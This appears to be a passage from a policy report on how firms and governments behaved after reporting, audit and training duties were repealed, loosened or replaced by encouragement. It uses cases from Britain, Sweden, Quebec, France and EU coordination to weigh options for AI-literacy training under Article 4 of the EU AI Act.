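Britain first encouraged listed companies to publish updates between their regular results, then required it, and later did neither. Before 2007, companies had to report their results twice a year, and regulators encouraged them to publish updates in between. From 2007, under an EU directive, they had to publish an "interim management statement" in the first and third quarters. The statement had to explain important events and describe the company's financial position in general terms, but did not need to contain accounts.

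The EU dropped its quarterly reporting requirement in 2013, hoping to reduce paperwork and encourage long-term investment, and the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, removed it in November 2014. Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, followed 471 companies to the end of 2015. Only 45 stopped reporting quarterly, so just over 90% continued.

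The study's other figures suggest that the 90% included many companies that had not chosen to report quarterly before the duty. Pozen and colleagues identified 224 companies that reported quarterly by choice before 2007 and 515 that started only when they had to, so about 30% had reported when it was only encouraged. Even if all 224 volunteers were still in the later sample of 471, the other 247 companies had either started under the duty or joined the market afterwards. Only 36 companies in this second group stopped, so at least 85% of the group carried on without a duty, although most of its members had not reported quarterly when regulators only encouraged it.

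This is good evidence that a temporary duty can establish a practice that encouragement could not. Pozen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the practice lasted. Companies had already set up the internal processes, so each further statement took little extra work. They still had to announce price-sensitive news promptly, and without regular statements they would have had to make more announcements at awkward moments. Some may have feared that investors would take silence as bad news, and others had competitors in the United States, where quarterly reporting is compulsory.

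The companies that stopped quarterly reporting were mostly small, and none had been giving investors forecasts of sales or earnings. Energy companies were the largest group, followed by utilities. Many energy companies lost money in 2015 and may not have wanted to report losses more often than they had to. At least one of the companies that stopped was large. National Grid, which runs much of Britain's power network, stopped in January 2015 and linked the decision to its long-term outlook, according to IR Magazine's *National Grid drops quarterly reporting to stress long term* (2015).

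However, the reports that companies kept publishing contained fairly little information. In 2005, 52% of the voluntary reporters included both sales and earnings in their quarterly reports. That share fell once the legal minimum required much less, and in 2009 only 5% of the companies that had started under the duty included both. Pozen and colleagues blame the flexible official guidelines. The low legal standard seems to have led the better reporters to disclose less, which is a risk for any duty as loosely worded as the new Article 4. The companies that continued after repeal published the same mostly descriptive statements. If the duty had required full accounts every quarter, continuing would have cost more and fewer companies would probably have done so.

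Repeal did little visible harm to investors in the short run. Analyst coverage fell faster at companies that stopped quarterly reporting than at the others, but the remaining analysts' forecasts did not become significantly less accurate. The companies that stopped did not invest more, although the EU had hoped they would. The study covers only about a year after repeal, and by 2016 the main association of British asset managers was calling for an end to quarterly reporting. Without investor pressure to keep reporting, more companies may have stopped later.

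Singapore removed its duty more selectively. Until 2020, companies worth more than 75 million Singapore dollars, about 70% of those on the exchange, had to report quarterly (Tan and Lo, 2020, *Changes to the quarterly reporting framework for SGX-listed companies*). From 7 February that year, the exchange's regulator kept the duty only for companies it considered riskier, such as those whose auditors had doubts about the accounts. There were initially 109 of these (Tan, *Quarterly reporting mandatory for 109 companies*). The regulator encouraged the others to publish voluntary updates (Mondo Visione) and tightened the rules on announcing important news as it arises.

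Researchers at Singapore Management University later concluded that the change had not hurt the market, according to the university's *Companies' choices pivotal under current quarterly reporting regime* (2024). The exchange's regulator supported their study, so independent confirmation might be useful. The finding also doesn't show whether companies kept reporting. The market could be unharmed because most of them did, or because investors had never needed the reports much.

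Still, Singapore kept the duty for companies whose own interest in reporting was least dependable, which addresses a weakness seen in the British figures. The British companies that stopped issuing the reports were disproportionately ones that had told investors little to begin with, so a regulator that releases every company at once will tend to lose the reports of reticent companies first.

American companies may soon provide a larger test. In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies file results twice a year instead of quarterly (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). The law firm A&O Shearman expects nearly all companies, including those that switch to half-yearly filing, to keep disclosing earnings every quarter because investors will demand it (*SEC proposes amendments to permit optional semiannual reporting*). The British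 experience supports that forecast. But American quarterly filings contain full financial statements, so companies have more to save by replacing them with short earnings announcements. Counting the companies that "still report quarterly" could therefore miss a considerable loss of detail.

### Audits of small companies

An audit costs more than a short statement to investors, and often nobody outside a small company asks for one. Sweden required every limited company formed from 1983 onwards to have a qualified auditor, mainly to fight economic crime. Since November 2010, a company can go without an auditor if it exceeds at most one of three limits two years running: 3 million kronor in turnover, 1.5 million kronor in assets and three employees. The change covered more than 250,000 companies, about 70% of the total.

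When Sweden abolished the audit duty for small limited companies, the government expected 40% of them to give up their auditor eventually. By the end of the 2015 financial year, about 60% had no audit, according to a Swedish National Audit Office study that accompanies the government's reply, *Riksrevisionens rapport om avskaffandet av revisionsplikten för små aktiebolag* (2018). Just over half of the companies that existed before the reform had dropped the audit, and about 70% of those founded since had none.

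That gap of roughly twenty percentage points fits the idea that existing firms keep a practice out of habit while new firms never take it up. The legal procedure also contributed, because an existing company had to change its articles of association at a shareholders' meeting to drop its auditor, whereas a new one could include the necessary clause in its first draft. But size may explain some of the gap, since new companies tend to be smaller, and smaller companies of any age were more likely to go without an auditor.

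The Audit Office estimated that companies that gave up their audits saved about 10,000 kronor a year on average, a little under 1% of turnover. Under the adoption model, the benefit of an audit to these companies, together with any outside pressure to have one, must have been worth less than that small saving plus the trouble of dealing with an auditor.

Lenders and outside owners explain much of the difference between companies that keep an audit and companies that don't. In a British survey of 790 small companies, Collis found that 42% would keep an audit if the law exempted them. Companies were more likely to want one if they were larger, normally gave their accounts to a bank, thought an audit would help their credit rating, or had shareholders outside the family who could not see the books. The survey recorded what companies said they would do, and most were much bigger than the Swedish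 ones, so the 42% doesn't measure how many companies actually keep an audit once exempted. The UK government's *The impact of exempting small companies from statutory audit* found that up to 90% of registered companies had probably benefited from the exemptions in 2015, but that some worried about losing lenders' confidence.

A hairdresser who owns the whole business and has no loan doesn't need an audit to reassure investors or lenders. In Sweden, 77% of companies in hairdressing, beauty and similar personal services had dropped the audit by 2015, the highest share of any sector; the lowest was 23%. Restaurants and taxi firms were also common among companies without an auditor. Swedish authorities regard many of these cash businesses as prone to tax evasion. So companies dropped the audit most often where it mainly benefited the tax authority, which, unlike a bank, cannot refuse to deal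 with them.

Formal errors in Swedish annual reports, such as missing notes or certificates, became more common after the reform, mostly among new companies without an auditor. The government replied that these statistics included audited companies, and that the share of reports sent back for correction fell between 2016 and 2017. In 2012, Denmark gave small holding companies the option to go without an audit. *Relief of the statutory audit obligation* (2019), by the Danish national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, reports that a later official evaluation also found more errors in the accounts of companies without an independent auditor. The similar results in two countries make it fairly likely that accounts get somewhat worse when companies drop the audit.

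The evidence on tax is weaker. The Swedish Audit Office matched companies that dropped the audit with similar ones that kept it. Four years later, those that dropped it reported nearly 10% less turnover and staff and paid nearly 7% less corporate tax. The Audit Office suspected that some were hiding income. But companies whose owners have decided not to expand need an auditor less and also grow more slowly, and matching on past results would not remove that difference. The government called slower growth a weak indicator of evasion, which seems right. The Danish evaluation found no difference in tax compliance between audited and unaudited holding companies, although these mainly own shares in other companies and have fewer chances to hide cash sales than a restaurant.

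Both governments had promised to watch for side effects. The Danish evaluation was due in 2016 but arrived in 2018. The Danish tax administration did not increase its checks, even though its ministry had estimated that it would need about ten more full-time staff. The Swedish government never carried out its planned evaluation. It gave the tax agency 40 million kronor a year and a new power to check companies' records early, but according to the Audit Office this did not reduce the errors in tax returns. Government measures meant to make up for a lost duty may therefore come late or achieve little, so lawmakers should not assume in advance that they will replace it.

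Repeal also proved hard to undo. The Audit Office recommended restoring the duty, but the government refused, partly because there were too few authorised auditors to do the work without a long transition. Their number had fallen since the reform. A profession that depends partly on legally required work shrinks when the requirement is removed, and the same could happen to trainers and assessors in other fields.

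### Suspended enforcement and repeal compared

The four cases do not show that suspending enforcement does less damage than repealing a duty, although there is reason to expect it would. A firm that stops a practice after repeal breaks no law, whereas a firm that stops while enforcement is suspended violates a duty that still exists. It may be sued by people other than the regulator, and enforcement may resume.

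| Practice | Type of downgrade | Share of firms that continued | When counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK pay gap reports | Enforcement suspended for one year | Between about 35% and 51% | The same reporting year |
| US due diligence on minerals | Enforcement suspended with no end date | About 94% of those with the duty | About one year later |
| UK quarterly statements | Repeal | Just over 90% | About one year later |
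| Swedish small-company audits | Repeal | A little under 50% of existing companies | About five years later |

These figures are not a reliable basis for comparing suspension with repeal, because the practices, firms and periods all differ. The Swedish count comes five years after the change and the British ones within about a year, so some of the gap between audits and quarterly statements may be due to that difference in timing. The pandemic probably lowered the pay gap figure a great deal.

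The cases suggest that the kind of suspension matters. British officials told employers that they did not expect to receive reports, so even a law-abiding manager could skip one in good conscience. SEC staff said only that they would not pursue companies over part of a rule. The yearly filing, with its deadline and public readership, stayed compulsory, so companies still had to decide what to put in it. Keeping one enforceable duty next to an unenforced one may be an easy way to sustain both.

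Cost and outside demand seem to explain what firms did better than the legal form of the duty does. By 2014 the British quarterly statement cost little to produce, and investors noticed if it was missing. The Swedish audit was a real expense every year, and at most small companies no lender or outside owner insisted on it. Within each country, too, companies that had little to do with outside investors or lenders were the most likely to stop.

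These cases give little evidence about the effect of encouragement alone. British officials encouraged pay gap reports in the same announcement that excused employers from making them, and Singapore encouraged updates while tightening a related duty. The clearest comparison is the British one before and after 2007. About 30% of the listed companies studied had adopted the practice when it was only encouraged, and the rest did so once it became a duty.

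### Practices that outsiders cannot see

All four practices produce a document that outsiders can read or request, but training staff or giving them time to check a machine's output usually does not. Analysts notice within weeks if a listed company stops issuing quarterly statements, while patients and insurers may never find out that a hospital has stopped teaching radiographers how its image-reading software fails. Outside pressure was probably the main reason British companies kept reporting, and it is much weaker when outsiders cannot observe the practice. The 90% retention rate for quarterly statements is therefore a poor guide to how many firms would keep training staff after repeal, and is very likely too high.

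The Swedish companies without outside lenders or owners are a closer match, since they too had almost nobody to impress. But an internal practice can be worth more to the firm than a published one. An employer gains little by announcing that it pays women less than men, for example, and may lose applicants. Training that prevents losses to the employer could survive repeal better than audits did at Swedish hair salons. Where the losses fall on job applicants or benefit claimants instead, training may fare as badly as the salons' audits did.

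Disclosure figures can also overstate how much of the underlying work companies still do. GAO counted companies that reported doing due diligence but could not observe whether they did it. Many of them failed to trace their minerals, and this came to light only because they had to publish what they had found. Firms do not have to file a similar report on their AI training, so cutbacks may go unnoticed.

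Nobody would automatically learn how many firms kept an internal practice once it became optional. No register records which European firms train their staff in AI, for example. Swedish auditors could count missing audits because companies file their accounts with a public register, and GAO could sample filings because the SEC publishes them. Even with a register, the Danish authorities lacked some of the information they needed to tell whether a company without an audit was allowed to go without one.

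## Workplace training duties that were loosened

In 2004 and again in 2015, Quebec released employers from a duty to spend money on staff training, and surveys covered firms before and after both changes. France dropped a similar spending requirement in 2014. Staff training is closer to what Article 4 of the AI Act requires than audits or quarterly statements are, although these duties did not concern AI.

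### How train-or-pay rules work

Under a train-or-pay rule, a firm must spend a set share of its payroll on training or pay the difference into a public fund. Quebec adopted such a rule in 1995 and set the share at 1%. A firm with a payroll of 3 million Canadian dollars has to spend 30,000 dollars a year. If it spends only 20,000, it owes the fund 10,000, which goes towards training projects elsewhere.

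The firm loses the 30,000 dollars either way, so training up to that amount costs it nothing extra, and even a mediocre course is better than none. Article 4 has no fine of its own, so Quebec's rule gave firms a much stronger financial reason to train, and lifting it should have had a larger effect than softening Article 4. But Quebec's rule gave firms that wanted to obey the law less reason to train, because they could comply by paying instead, whereas a manager who wants to obey Article 4 has to do something about training.

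Before its training law, Quebec encouraged workplace training with a tax credit. Savard and Blais (2020), in *Rapport d'évaluation*, an evaluation for the province's employment ministry, note that the law replaced this credit, which had produced mixed results. According to Dostie (2012), in *Do Train-or-Pay Schemes Really Increase Training Levels?*, the government abandoned the credit because it was complex and a burden to administer.

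By 1998 the duty covered every firm with a payroll above 250,000 dollars. In the early 2000s, 68% to 70% of firms with payrolls between 250,000 and 500,000 dollars met the requirement, compared with 87% to 88% of those above 1 million. In 2004 the government raised the threshold to 1 million, arguing that the rule gave smaller firms more paperwork than training, and the number of firms covered fell from 37,346 to 10,832. In 2015 it raised the threshold to 2 million for much the same reason, and the number fell from 17,667 to 8,856.

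### What firms did after the 2015 change

Quebec's statistics institute asked employers about their training in 2014 and again in 2018. The survey was compulsory, and 86% of the sample answered the second time. It counted structured training (planned activities such as courses, seminars and workshops) but not what people learn informally from colleagues.

| Annual payroll (Canadian dollars) | Under the duty in 2014? | Under the duty in 2018? | Offered structured training in 2014 | Offered it in 2018 |
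|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 to 500,000 | No | No | 38.7% | 40.9% |
| 500,000 to 1 million | No | No | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| 1 million to 2 million | Yes | No | 85.4% | 70.7% |
| 2 million or more | Yes | Yes | 95.1% | 93.7% |

The share of released firms offering training fell by almost 15 percentage points, while the share among other firms barely changed. Savard and Blais compared the released firms with all the others and estimated that the change in the law had reduced the share offering training by 14 to 17 points.

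Two narrower comparisons are more trustworthy because the firms are more alike. Training at released firms with payrolls below 1.5 million fell by 10 to 11.5 points relative to firms with payrolls just under 1 million. This estimate is lower because training also fell in the comparison firms, from 62.8% to 54.6%, although the law had not changed for them. Training at released firms with payrolls above 1.5 million fell by about 14 points relative to firms just above the new threshold. The true effect is therefore probably between 10 and 14 points.

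That implies a retention rate of roughly 84% to 88% after three years, a little below the British figure for quarterly statements. This is a net figure because the survey did not follow individual firms. It can also overstate how much training firms kept, since a firm that cut its programme from ten courses to one still counts as offering training.

Among firms released from the duty, the share offering training fell by 8 percentage points in those that had recently introduced new technology or reorganised their work, compared with 17 points in the rest. The fall was about 10 points in service industries with many highly qualified staff, 18 in manufacturing and 21 in construction. The smaller fall among firms that had changed how they work is mildly encouraging for AI literacy, because redesigning work around an AI system is the same kind of change. This may not extend to firms whose clerks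 have started using a free chatbot, since those firms may not think they have changed anything.

Of the released firms that offered no structured training in 2018, 57.3% said that the law no longer applied to them, the most common reason, and 38.6% said that their staff did not need training. This suggests that many managers stopped training, or never started, without having decided that it was useless.

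### Whether informal training replaced courses

A fall in courses matters less if staff learn the same things from colleagues. Savard and Blais did not measure informal training, but they doubted that firms had turned to it. The share of firms without structured training that gave a preference for informal training as a reason fell from 62% in 2014 to 47.8% in 2018.

Those percentages are misleading because the group of firms without structured training had doubled in size. The share of all firms in the payroll bracket that offered no structured training and preferred informal training rose from about 9% to 14%. Some firms therefore probably replaced structured training with informal training.

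Dostie, an economist in Montreal, tested the effect of the 2004 change using a Statistics Canada survey that asked separately about classroom and on-the-job training. The study compared workplaces with payrolls between $250,000 and $1 million with smaller and larger ones, then compared this difference with the one in Ontario, where no such change took place. The reform lowered the share of employees receiving classroom training by 7.1 percentage points and raised the share receiving on-the-job training by 10.9 points. In the published version, Dostie (2015) concluded that the policy had changed how firms trained their employees but not how much.

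The evidence that on-the-job training fully replaced classroom training is weak. The study's margins of error put the effect on classroom training between a fall of 15 points and a rise of 1, and the effect on on-the-job training between almost nothing and a rise of 21. Without the Ontario comparison, the rise in on-the-job training shrinks to 3.7 points, which could easily be chance. *Quels sont les impacts de la Loi favorisant le développement* (Dostie 2010), an earlier report based on workers' own answers, found an even larger rise of 15.8 points but warned that it was hard to say whether the reform had caused such changes. Both Quebec reforms seem to have reduced formal courses, but how much informal training made up for the loss is still uncertain.

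Some of the apparent switch may also be a change of label. On-the-job teaching could count towards the 1% if the firm had a written plan with an objective and a set duration. Suppose a print shop's foreman taught new employees to run the press under such a plan. Once released from the duty, the shop could drop the plan without changing the teaching, and a survey would then record less structured training and more informal training.

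Informal training is not necessarily worse. Quebec workers who rated the ways they had learned thought practising the task had improved their skills the most. But learning from a colleague works only if the colleague knows the subject. An office that adopted an AI system last month may have nobody who knows how it fails, so its staff could easily teach each other to accept the system's summaries without opening the original documents.

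### Money, hours and skill

Quebec's law measures training by how much is spent on it. The Ministère de l'Emploi et de la Solidarité sociale acknowledges in its official five-year review, *Loi favorisant le développement et la reconnaissance des compétences de la main-d'œuvre* (2023), that it cannot assess the quality of the training firms choose. Its main indicator, spending, takes no account of a course's aims, its length or trainees' opinions of it.

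The amount a firm spends on training is a poor measure of how many hours its employees train, and neither figure is enough to tell whether they gained new skills. With 30,000 dollars, a firm could give sixty employees a day's practice on the machines they use or send four managers to a conference. Either would satisfy the law, provided the expenses were eligible.

Even the spending figures are doubtful. In 2018 the firms under the duty declared about 1.1 billion dollars of training on a payroll of 114.2 billion, very close to the 1% minimum. They may spend no more than that. Or many may stop adding up receipts once they reach 1%, because they gain nothing by declaring more, and the total would then understate what they spend.

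Employers told the ministry that it was complicated to work out which training expenses counted. They also had to file one declaration with the tax authority and a second, describing their training, with the ministry. Fewer than 60% filed the second one in 2020, and the ministry had little use for the answers because it could not check them. *Loi du 1%* (Meilleur, Bédard and colleagues, 2025) reports that Quebec abolished this second declaration in 2024. It also cites a 2023 survey by the province's professional order for human resources advisers, in which 79% of respondents considered the burden of accounting for expenses high. Firms with well-organised training can obtain a certificate that exempts them from reporting, but fewer than 3% use it.

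This doesn't show that the duty produced only paperwork. Most of the complaints are about accounting, and a firm can have badly designed forms and useful courses at the same time. In *Maintien du rapport de mise en œuvre de la Loi* (2026), a letter to legislators, the Ordre des conseillers en ressources humaines agréés calls the law necessary and asks for more flexibility. The order's members organise training for a living, which gives them a reason to defend the duty, but they also have to fill in the forms.

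There is little evidence on learning either way. *Quebec's 1% Act at 30* (Dostie, Merrigan and Dufour, 2026) concludes that the law made employers substantially more likely to offer training, but that its effectiveness is hard to judge without proper data. A longer report on the same law, *Étude rétrospective et prospective de la loi favorisant le développement* (2026), notes that there are no studies of the training's quality or its effect on productivity. It also finds that other provinces' training subsidies have many administrative problems of their own and do not clearly work better. Canadian HR Reporter's *Quebec firms training more but not improving bottom line* describes an older comparison in which Quebec firms spent more on training than Ontario firms, with little apparent effect on profits. This is only weak evidence against the training, because profits depend on many other things.

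The professional order wrote its letter because a bill before the Quebec legislature in March 2026, meant to reduce administrative burdens, would have ended the government's duty to publish the five-year reviews. Quebecers may soon have less information about the law as a result.

### France's change from paying to training

France's train-or-pay rule was heavier than Quebec's. A critique reprinted by INSP (2017), the French school for senior civil servants, puts the obligation at 1.6% of payroll for firms with more than 20 employees and argues that it made training spending less efficient. In 2014, such firms had to pay 0.7% of payroll to approved bodies that collected training money, according to Dares (2015), the labour ministry's statistics department. The remaining 0.9% was for the firm's own training plan.

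The law of 5 March 2014 abolished the set amount for the plan, and officials stopped checking which expenses counted towards it. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government described these checks as extremely technical and a source of legal uncertainty for firms. The general duty to train employees remained. A follow-up report from the Assemblée nationale summed up the change as a move from a duty to pay to a duty to train.

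French firms were therefore in roughly the same position as firms under the new Article 4, with a duty to train staff but no figure for an inspector to check. Larger firms had more training per employee to lose. Insee, the national statistics office, reports that 15.6% of employees in firms with 10 to 19 staff received training in 2014, compared with 55.9% in firms with at least 2,000. Those who were trained received similar amounts, about 26 hours each in the smallest firms and 28 in the largest. Averaged over all employees, that is 4 hours a year in the small firms and 16 in the large ones.

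The old spending requirement probably had little influence on the largest firms, which, according to the critique, generally spent more than the minimum anyway. In the smallest firms, about five in six employees received no training even while the requirement was in force. This suggests that the requirement had little effect on who received training, but does not prove it, since even fewer employees in small firms might have been trained without it.

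France is a worse test than Quebec of what happens when such a duty ends. The change applied across the country at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. It also coincided with a new personal account in which workers build up an entitlement to training. An increase in training after 2014 could be due to the account, and could hide a fall in the training employers provided. According to the follow-up report, the government had delivered none of the reports parliament requested.

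### Required and encouraged training in EU cybersecurity law

Article 20(2) of the EU's NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires member states to make cybersecurity training mandatory for members of an organisation's management body. Member states need only encourage the organisation to offer similar training to its employees regularly. In November 2025, the Commission proposed almost the same arrangement for AI literacy as NIS2 has for employees.

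Employers tend to train managers more than other employees. In Quebec in 2018, they trained 50.1% of managers and 36% of production staff, under a law that favoured neither group. A fourteen-point gap between managers and employees under NIS2 would therefore be no evidence that requiring training works better than encouraging it.

Employee training is not purely voluntary under NIS2 either, because Article 21 lists cybersecurity training among the measures organisations must take to manage their risks. A hospital that trained only its board could therefore comply with Article 20 and still breach Article 21. A fairer test would compare employees of similar organisations in different countries, because NIS2 sets a minimum and lets governments go further. Some governments could explicitly require staff training while others only encourage it.

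## The open method of coordination and EU recommendations to governments

The Commission's 2025 proposal would have made governments responsible for encouraging AI training, but set no minimum level of encouragement. EU governments have taken on similar tasks in employment, education and equal pay for almost thirty years. They have usually written the reports they promised but often missed the targets.

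Much of this work follows the open method of coordination, an EU procedure in which governments agree common objectives, report progress and compare practices without binding law. The EU uses this method mostly where it has little power to legislate. For example, the treaties forbid it to harmonise national laws on education and vocational training, so it could not have issued a directive requiring every country to train more adults.

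### How the method works

The method grew out of the European Employment Strategy. In 1997, about one in ten EU workers was unemployed. Governments wanted a common response, but none wanted the EU to write their labour laws. That October they signed the Amsterdam Treaty, which gave the EU a coordinating role. A month later, national leaders agreed in Luxembourg to start coordinating employment policy before the treaty was ratified.

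Each year, the Council adopted employment guidelines and governments wrote plans for following them. Under one early guideline, governments were to offer unemployed young people a new start, such as a job or a training place, within six months. Each government decided how to do this. The Council could send a recommendation to a government that was doing badly, but could not fine a government for ignoring it.

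National leaders named the method and extended it to other fields at their Lisbon summit in March 2000. The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000) set out its main elements, which work roughly as follows if the aim is to get more adults into training:

1. Governments agree on a common objective and a timetable, such as a higher share of adults in training within ten years.
2. They choose an indicator, such as the share of adults who took a course recently, and a benchmark to compare it with.
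3. Each government sets its own targets and picks its own measures. One might subsidise evening classes and another might give workers a right to study leave.
4. Governments report their results, and officials from other countries question them in a peer review.

Recommendations to individual countries are a fifth step in some fields, including employment. Other fields stop at the peer review.

The Lisbon summit also involved heads of government more closely. According to *Open Method of Coordination 2* (2018), they would spend each spring meeting reviewing progress, using a report from the Commission. A prime minister with poor figures would have to discuss them with 14 colleagues. In the adoption model, the method relies on m, pressure from peers, because the expected penalty is zero. It also lowers c a little, since a government can copy a programme that another country has already tested.

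### Whether the method changes what governments do

The best-known case for the method is *The Open Method of Co-ordination in Action* (2005), a collection of studies on employment and social inclusion that Zeitlin and Pochet edited with Lars Magnusson. The studies found that the method had changed how national officials thought about problems and which problems they worked on. Ideas such as keeping older people in work, instead of paying them to retire early, moved up national agendas. Ministries that had rarely worked together had to write joint reports, and countries improved their statistics to allow comparison between countries.

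Governments seldom copied another country's programme outright. More often, they learned indirectly, by seeing their results next to those of countries that did better. Campaigners and officials inside a country also used the EU's objectives to support reforms they already wanted. A junior minister who had failed to get money for childcare could now point out that the government had signed up to a European objective.

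It is hard to tell how much of this the method caused. Governments wrote the guidelines together, and each tried to get its own policies into them. A country whose policy later matched a guideline may have followed the guideline or proposed it.

Copeland and ter Haar, by contrast, concluded in *A Toothless Bite?* (2013) that the European Employment Strategy was a weak tool for changing national policy. One reason to expect this is that governments, like firms, can comply symbolically. A government can fill its yearly report with programmes it had already planned, and so appear to comply without having done anything because of the guidelines.

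The employment figures fit the sceptical view slightly better. At Lisbon, EU leaders aimed for 70% of working-age people, and more than 60% of women, to have jobs by 2010. The rates that year were about 64% and 58%. The financial crisis explains part of the shortfall, but overall employment had peaked at about 66% in 2008, so the EU would probably have missed the main target anyway. Missing a target doesn't prove that the method had no effect, because employment might have been lower without it.

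The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they emphasise different outcomes. A method can change what officials discuss and measure without changing many laws or budgets. But a new ministry agenda does little for training in firms unless it leads to money, advice or rules that reach employers.

In *Why the Open Method of Coordination Is Bad for You* (2007), the lawyer Vassilis Hatzopoulos argued that the method could be harmful as well as ineffective. Ministers and officials agree on objectives with little involvement from parliaments, and courts have almost nothing to review. The EU can also use the method instead of binding law in fields where it has the power to legislate.

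Supporters of the open method of coordination have a good argument where the EU has no power to legislate, because the alternative is usually no EU action. That argument doesn't apply to AI literacy, because the Commission planned to replace an existing duty with encouragement, which is the kind of substitution Hatzopoulos was worried about.

### Three targets for adult learning

Adult learning is a useful test because governments set numerical targets for it and Eurostat measured the results. It is also close to the subject of Article 4, since employers provide or pay for much of the training adults take.

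| Target year | Target for adults aged 25 to 64 | Period in which they must have taken part | EU result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 12.5% | The previous four weeks | 9.1% in 2010 |
| 2020 | 15% | The previous four weeks | 9.2% in 2020 |
| 2030 | 60% | The previous twelve months | 39.5% in 2022 |

Governments missed the 2010 target for adult participation in training by more than three percentage points, then agreed on a higher target and missed it by nearly six. The pandemic contributed to the second shortfall. Participation was 10.8% in 2019, before classrooms closed. Britain's departure from the EU also lowered the average, because British adults trained more than most.

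Other changes in the data made progress look greater than it was. In 2013, France changed its survey questions, and the reported share of French adults in learning jumped from about 6% to about 18%, though actual participation had not tripled in a year. France had about an eighth of the EU's adults, so a 12-point jump there would add about 1.5 points to the EU average, roughly the amount it rose that year. Most of the apparent progress in the first half of the decade therefore came from the change to the French survey.

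The open method of coordination seems to have done little for the countries furthest behind, which had the most to learn from the others. In 2010, more than 30% of Danish adults had recently taken part in learning, compared with under 2% in Romania and Bulgaria. Ten years later, both countries were still under 2%. Their officials could read about Danish adult education but could not easily copy its budget or the habits of Danish employers.

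No single government was responsible for the failure, because the 2010 and 2020 targets were averages for the whole EU, and governments had stated that they were not targets for individual countries. Even a country at 2% had not broken a commitment. Governments partly fixed this for 2030 by setting national targets, but these amount to an EU average of 57.6%, so the EU would miss its 60% target if every country only just met its own.

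The 2030 target looks far more ambitious than the earlier ones mainly because it counts learning over a whole year instead of four weeks, but it is still demanding. In Eurostat's adult education survey, the share of adults in learning rose from 37.4% in 2016 to 39.5% in 2022, or about 0.35 percentage points a year. To reach 60% by 2030, it would have to rise by nearly 2.6 points a year, more than seven times as fast.

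Even if the EU reached the target, adults might not have learned much more than before, because someone who attends one afternoon seminar in a year counts as much as someone who completes a degree. A government could therefore raise its figure most cheaply by enrolling many people in very short courses. A target for the share of staff with "AI training" would have the same weakness.

### Yearly recommendations to each country

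Since 2011, the EU has sent every member government recommendations each year on matters such as pensions, taxes and training. They are part of the European Semester, an annual review of national budgets and economic policies. These recommendations ought to work better than a shared benchmark, because each is addressed to one country and outlines what that country should do.

Governments have fully carried out fairly few of the EU's recommendations. Darvas and Leandro, economists at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, scored governments' progress and found that the implementation rate fell from about 40% in 2011 to 29% in 2014. They also found that governments followed these recommendations about as often as those of the OECD, an international organisation with no power over them. If that is right, the EU's more elaborate procedure added little pressure.

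Efstathiou and Wolff, also at Bruegel, found in *Is the European Semester Effective and Useful?* (2018) that implementation of EU recommendations had worsened in the previous few years, especially in countries with excessive economic imbalances. The EU watches those countries most closely, so closer supervision without penalties does not seem to have been enough.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as implementation. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2020 that governments had fully or substantially implemented 26% of the recommendations issued from 2011 to 2018, made "some progress" on 44%, and made little or no progress on the other 30%. Counting "some progress" as implementation raises the rate from 26% to 70%.

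"Some progress" is a lenient rating. A government may earn it by announcing a reform and drafting a bill, even if it loses an election before employers or workers notice any difference. But one year is too short for something like a pension reform, so the auditors' longer period gives a fairer picture than annual scores.

Even the 26% implementation rate is probably higher than the share of recommendations that cause reforms. The Commission talks to governments before writing its recommendations and knows their plans, so it recommends some reforms that were already coming.

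From 2021, the EU tied money to many of these recommendations. To receive grants and loans from its pandemic recovery fund, a government had to write a plan that addressed a significant share of the recommendations it had recently received, and the Commission paid only as the government reached agreed milestones. Later implementation rates therefore reflect both the advice and the money. They are a poor guide to Article 4's effect on AI literacy, because Article 4 comes with no comparable fund.

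The Youth Guarantee is another case where money helped. In 2013, the Council recommended that every young person who left school or lost a job should get an offer of work, education or training within four months. All member states set up schemes. The recommendation had no more legal force than the adult-learning benchmarks, but it described a specific service, and the EU initially provided about 6.4 billion euros for the regions with the worst youth unemployment. Governments did far more than write a report, although young people did not always get a good offer in time.

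### Pay transparency, from a recommendation to a directive

The European Commission's March 2014 recommendation on pay transparency had to pass through governments to reach employers. It proposed four measures to make differences between men's and women's pay easier to see. Employees could get a right to ask what men and women earned for the same work. Employers with at least 50 staff could report average pay by sex, and those with at least 250 could carry out pay audits. Unions and employers could discuss equal pay in collective bargaining.

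The Commission asked each government to adopt at least one of the four measures. The request was modest, and some countries already met it. But when the Commission reviewed progress in November 2017, more than three and a half years later, about a third of member states had no pay transparency measures.

Some of the countries that did act would have done so anyway. Britain, then still an EU member, introduced pay gap reporting in 2017, but its parliament had created the power to require it in 2010, four years before the recommendation.

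Germany's 2017 pay transparency law makes it possible to trace the recommendation through to firms. The law gave people in workplaces with more than 200 employees the right to ask what comparable colleagues of the other sex earned. It also called on private employers with more than 500 employees to audit their pay structures, but did not require them to.

According to the German government's 2019 evaluation, 45% of firms with more than 500 employees had reviewed their pay structures since the law took effect. So had 43% of firms with 201 to 500 employees, although the law had not asked them to. Larger firms have bigger personnel departments and would probably review pay more often anyway, so the request may have had almost no effect. But smaller firms may also have reacted to the public debate about the law, in which case the comparison understates the law's influence. The right to information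 was not much more effective, as only about 4% of employees in workplaces with more than 200 staff had used it.

The EU then adopted a binding law, Directive 2023/970, in 2023. It requires employers to tell applicants the starting pay or pay range early enough for them to negotiate, and bans questions about what applicants earned before. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), employers also may not stop workers from disclosing their pay when they do so to enforce their right to equal pay. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, says the directive's minimum requirements cover public and private employers of every size.

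The binding directive covers fewer employers than the recommendation. Only those with at least 100 staff will have to report their pay gaps, while the recommendation had suggested a threshold of 50. Governments may have been more willing to accept the lower threshold when they could ignore it. But the directive adds enforcement, including penalties and compensation for workers. An employer with a gap of 5% or more that it cannot justify or correct must also review its pay with workers' representatives.

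A directive does not bind private employers until a government writes it into national law, and governments had until 7 June 2026 to do that for the EU's pay transparency directive. Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta met the deadline and Greece followed in July, according to *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, a tracker from the pay software company Trusaic, updated on 2 November. No other country had fully adopted the rules by that date.

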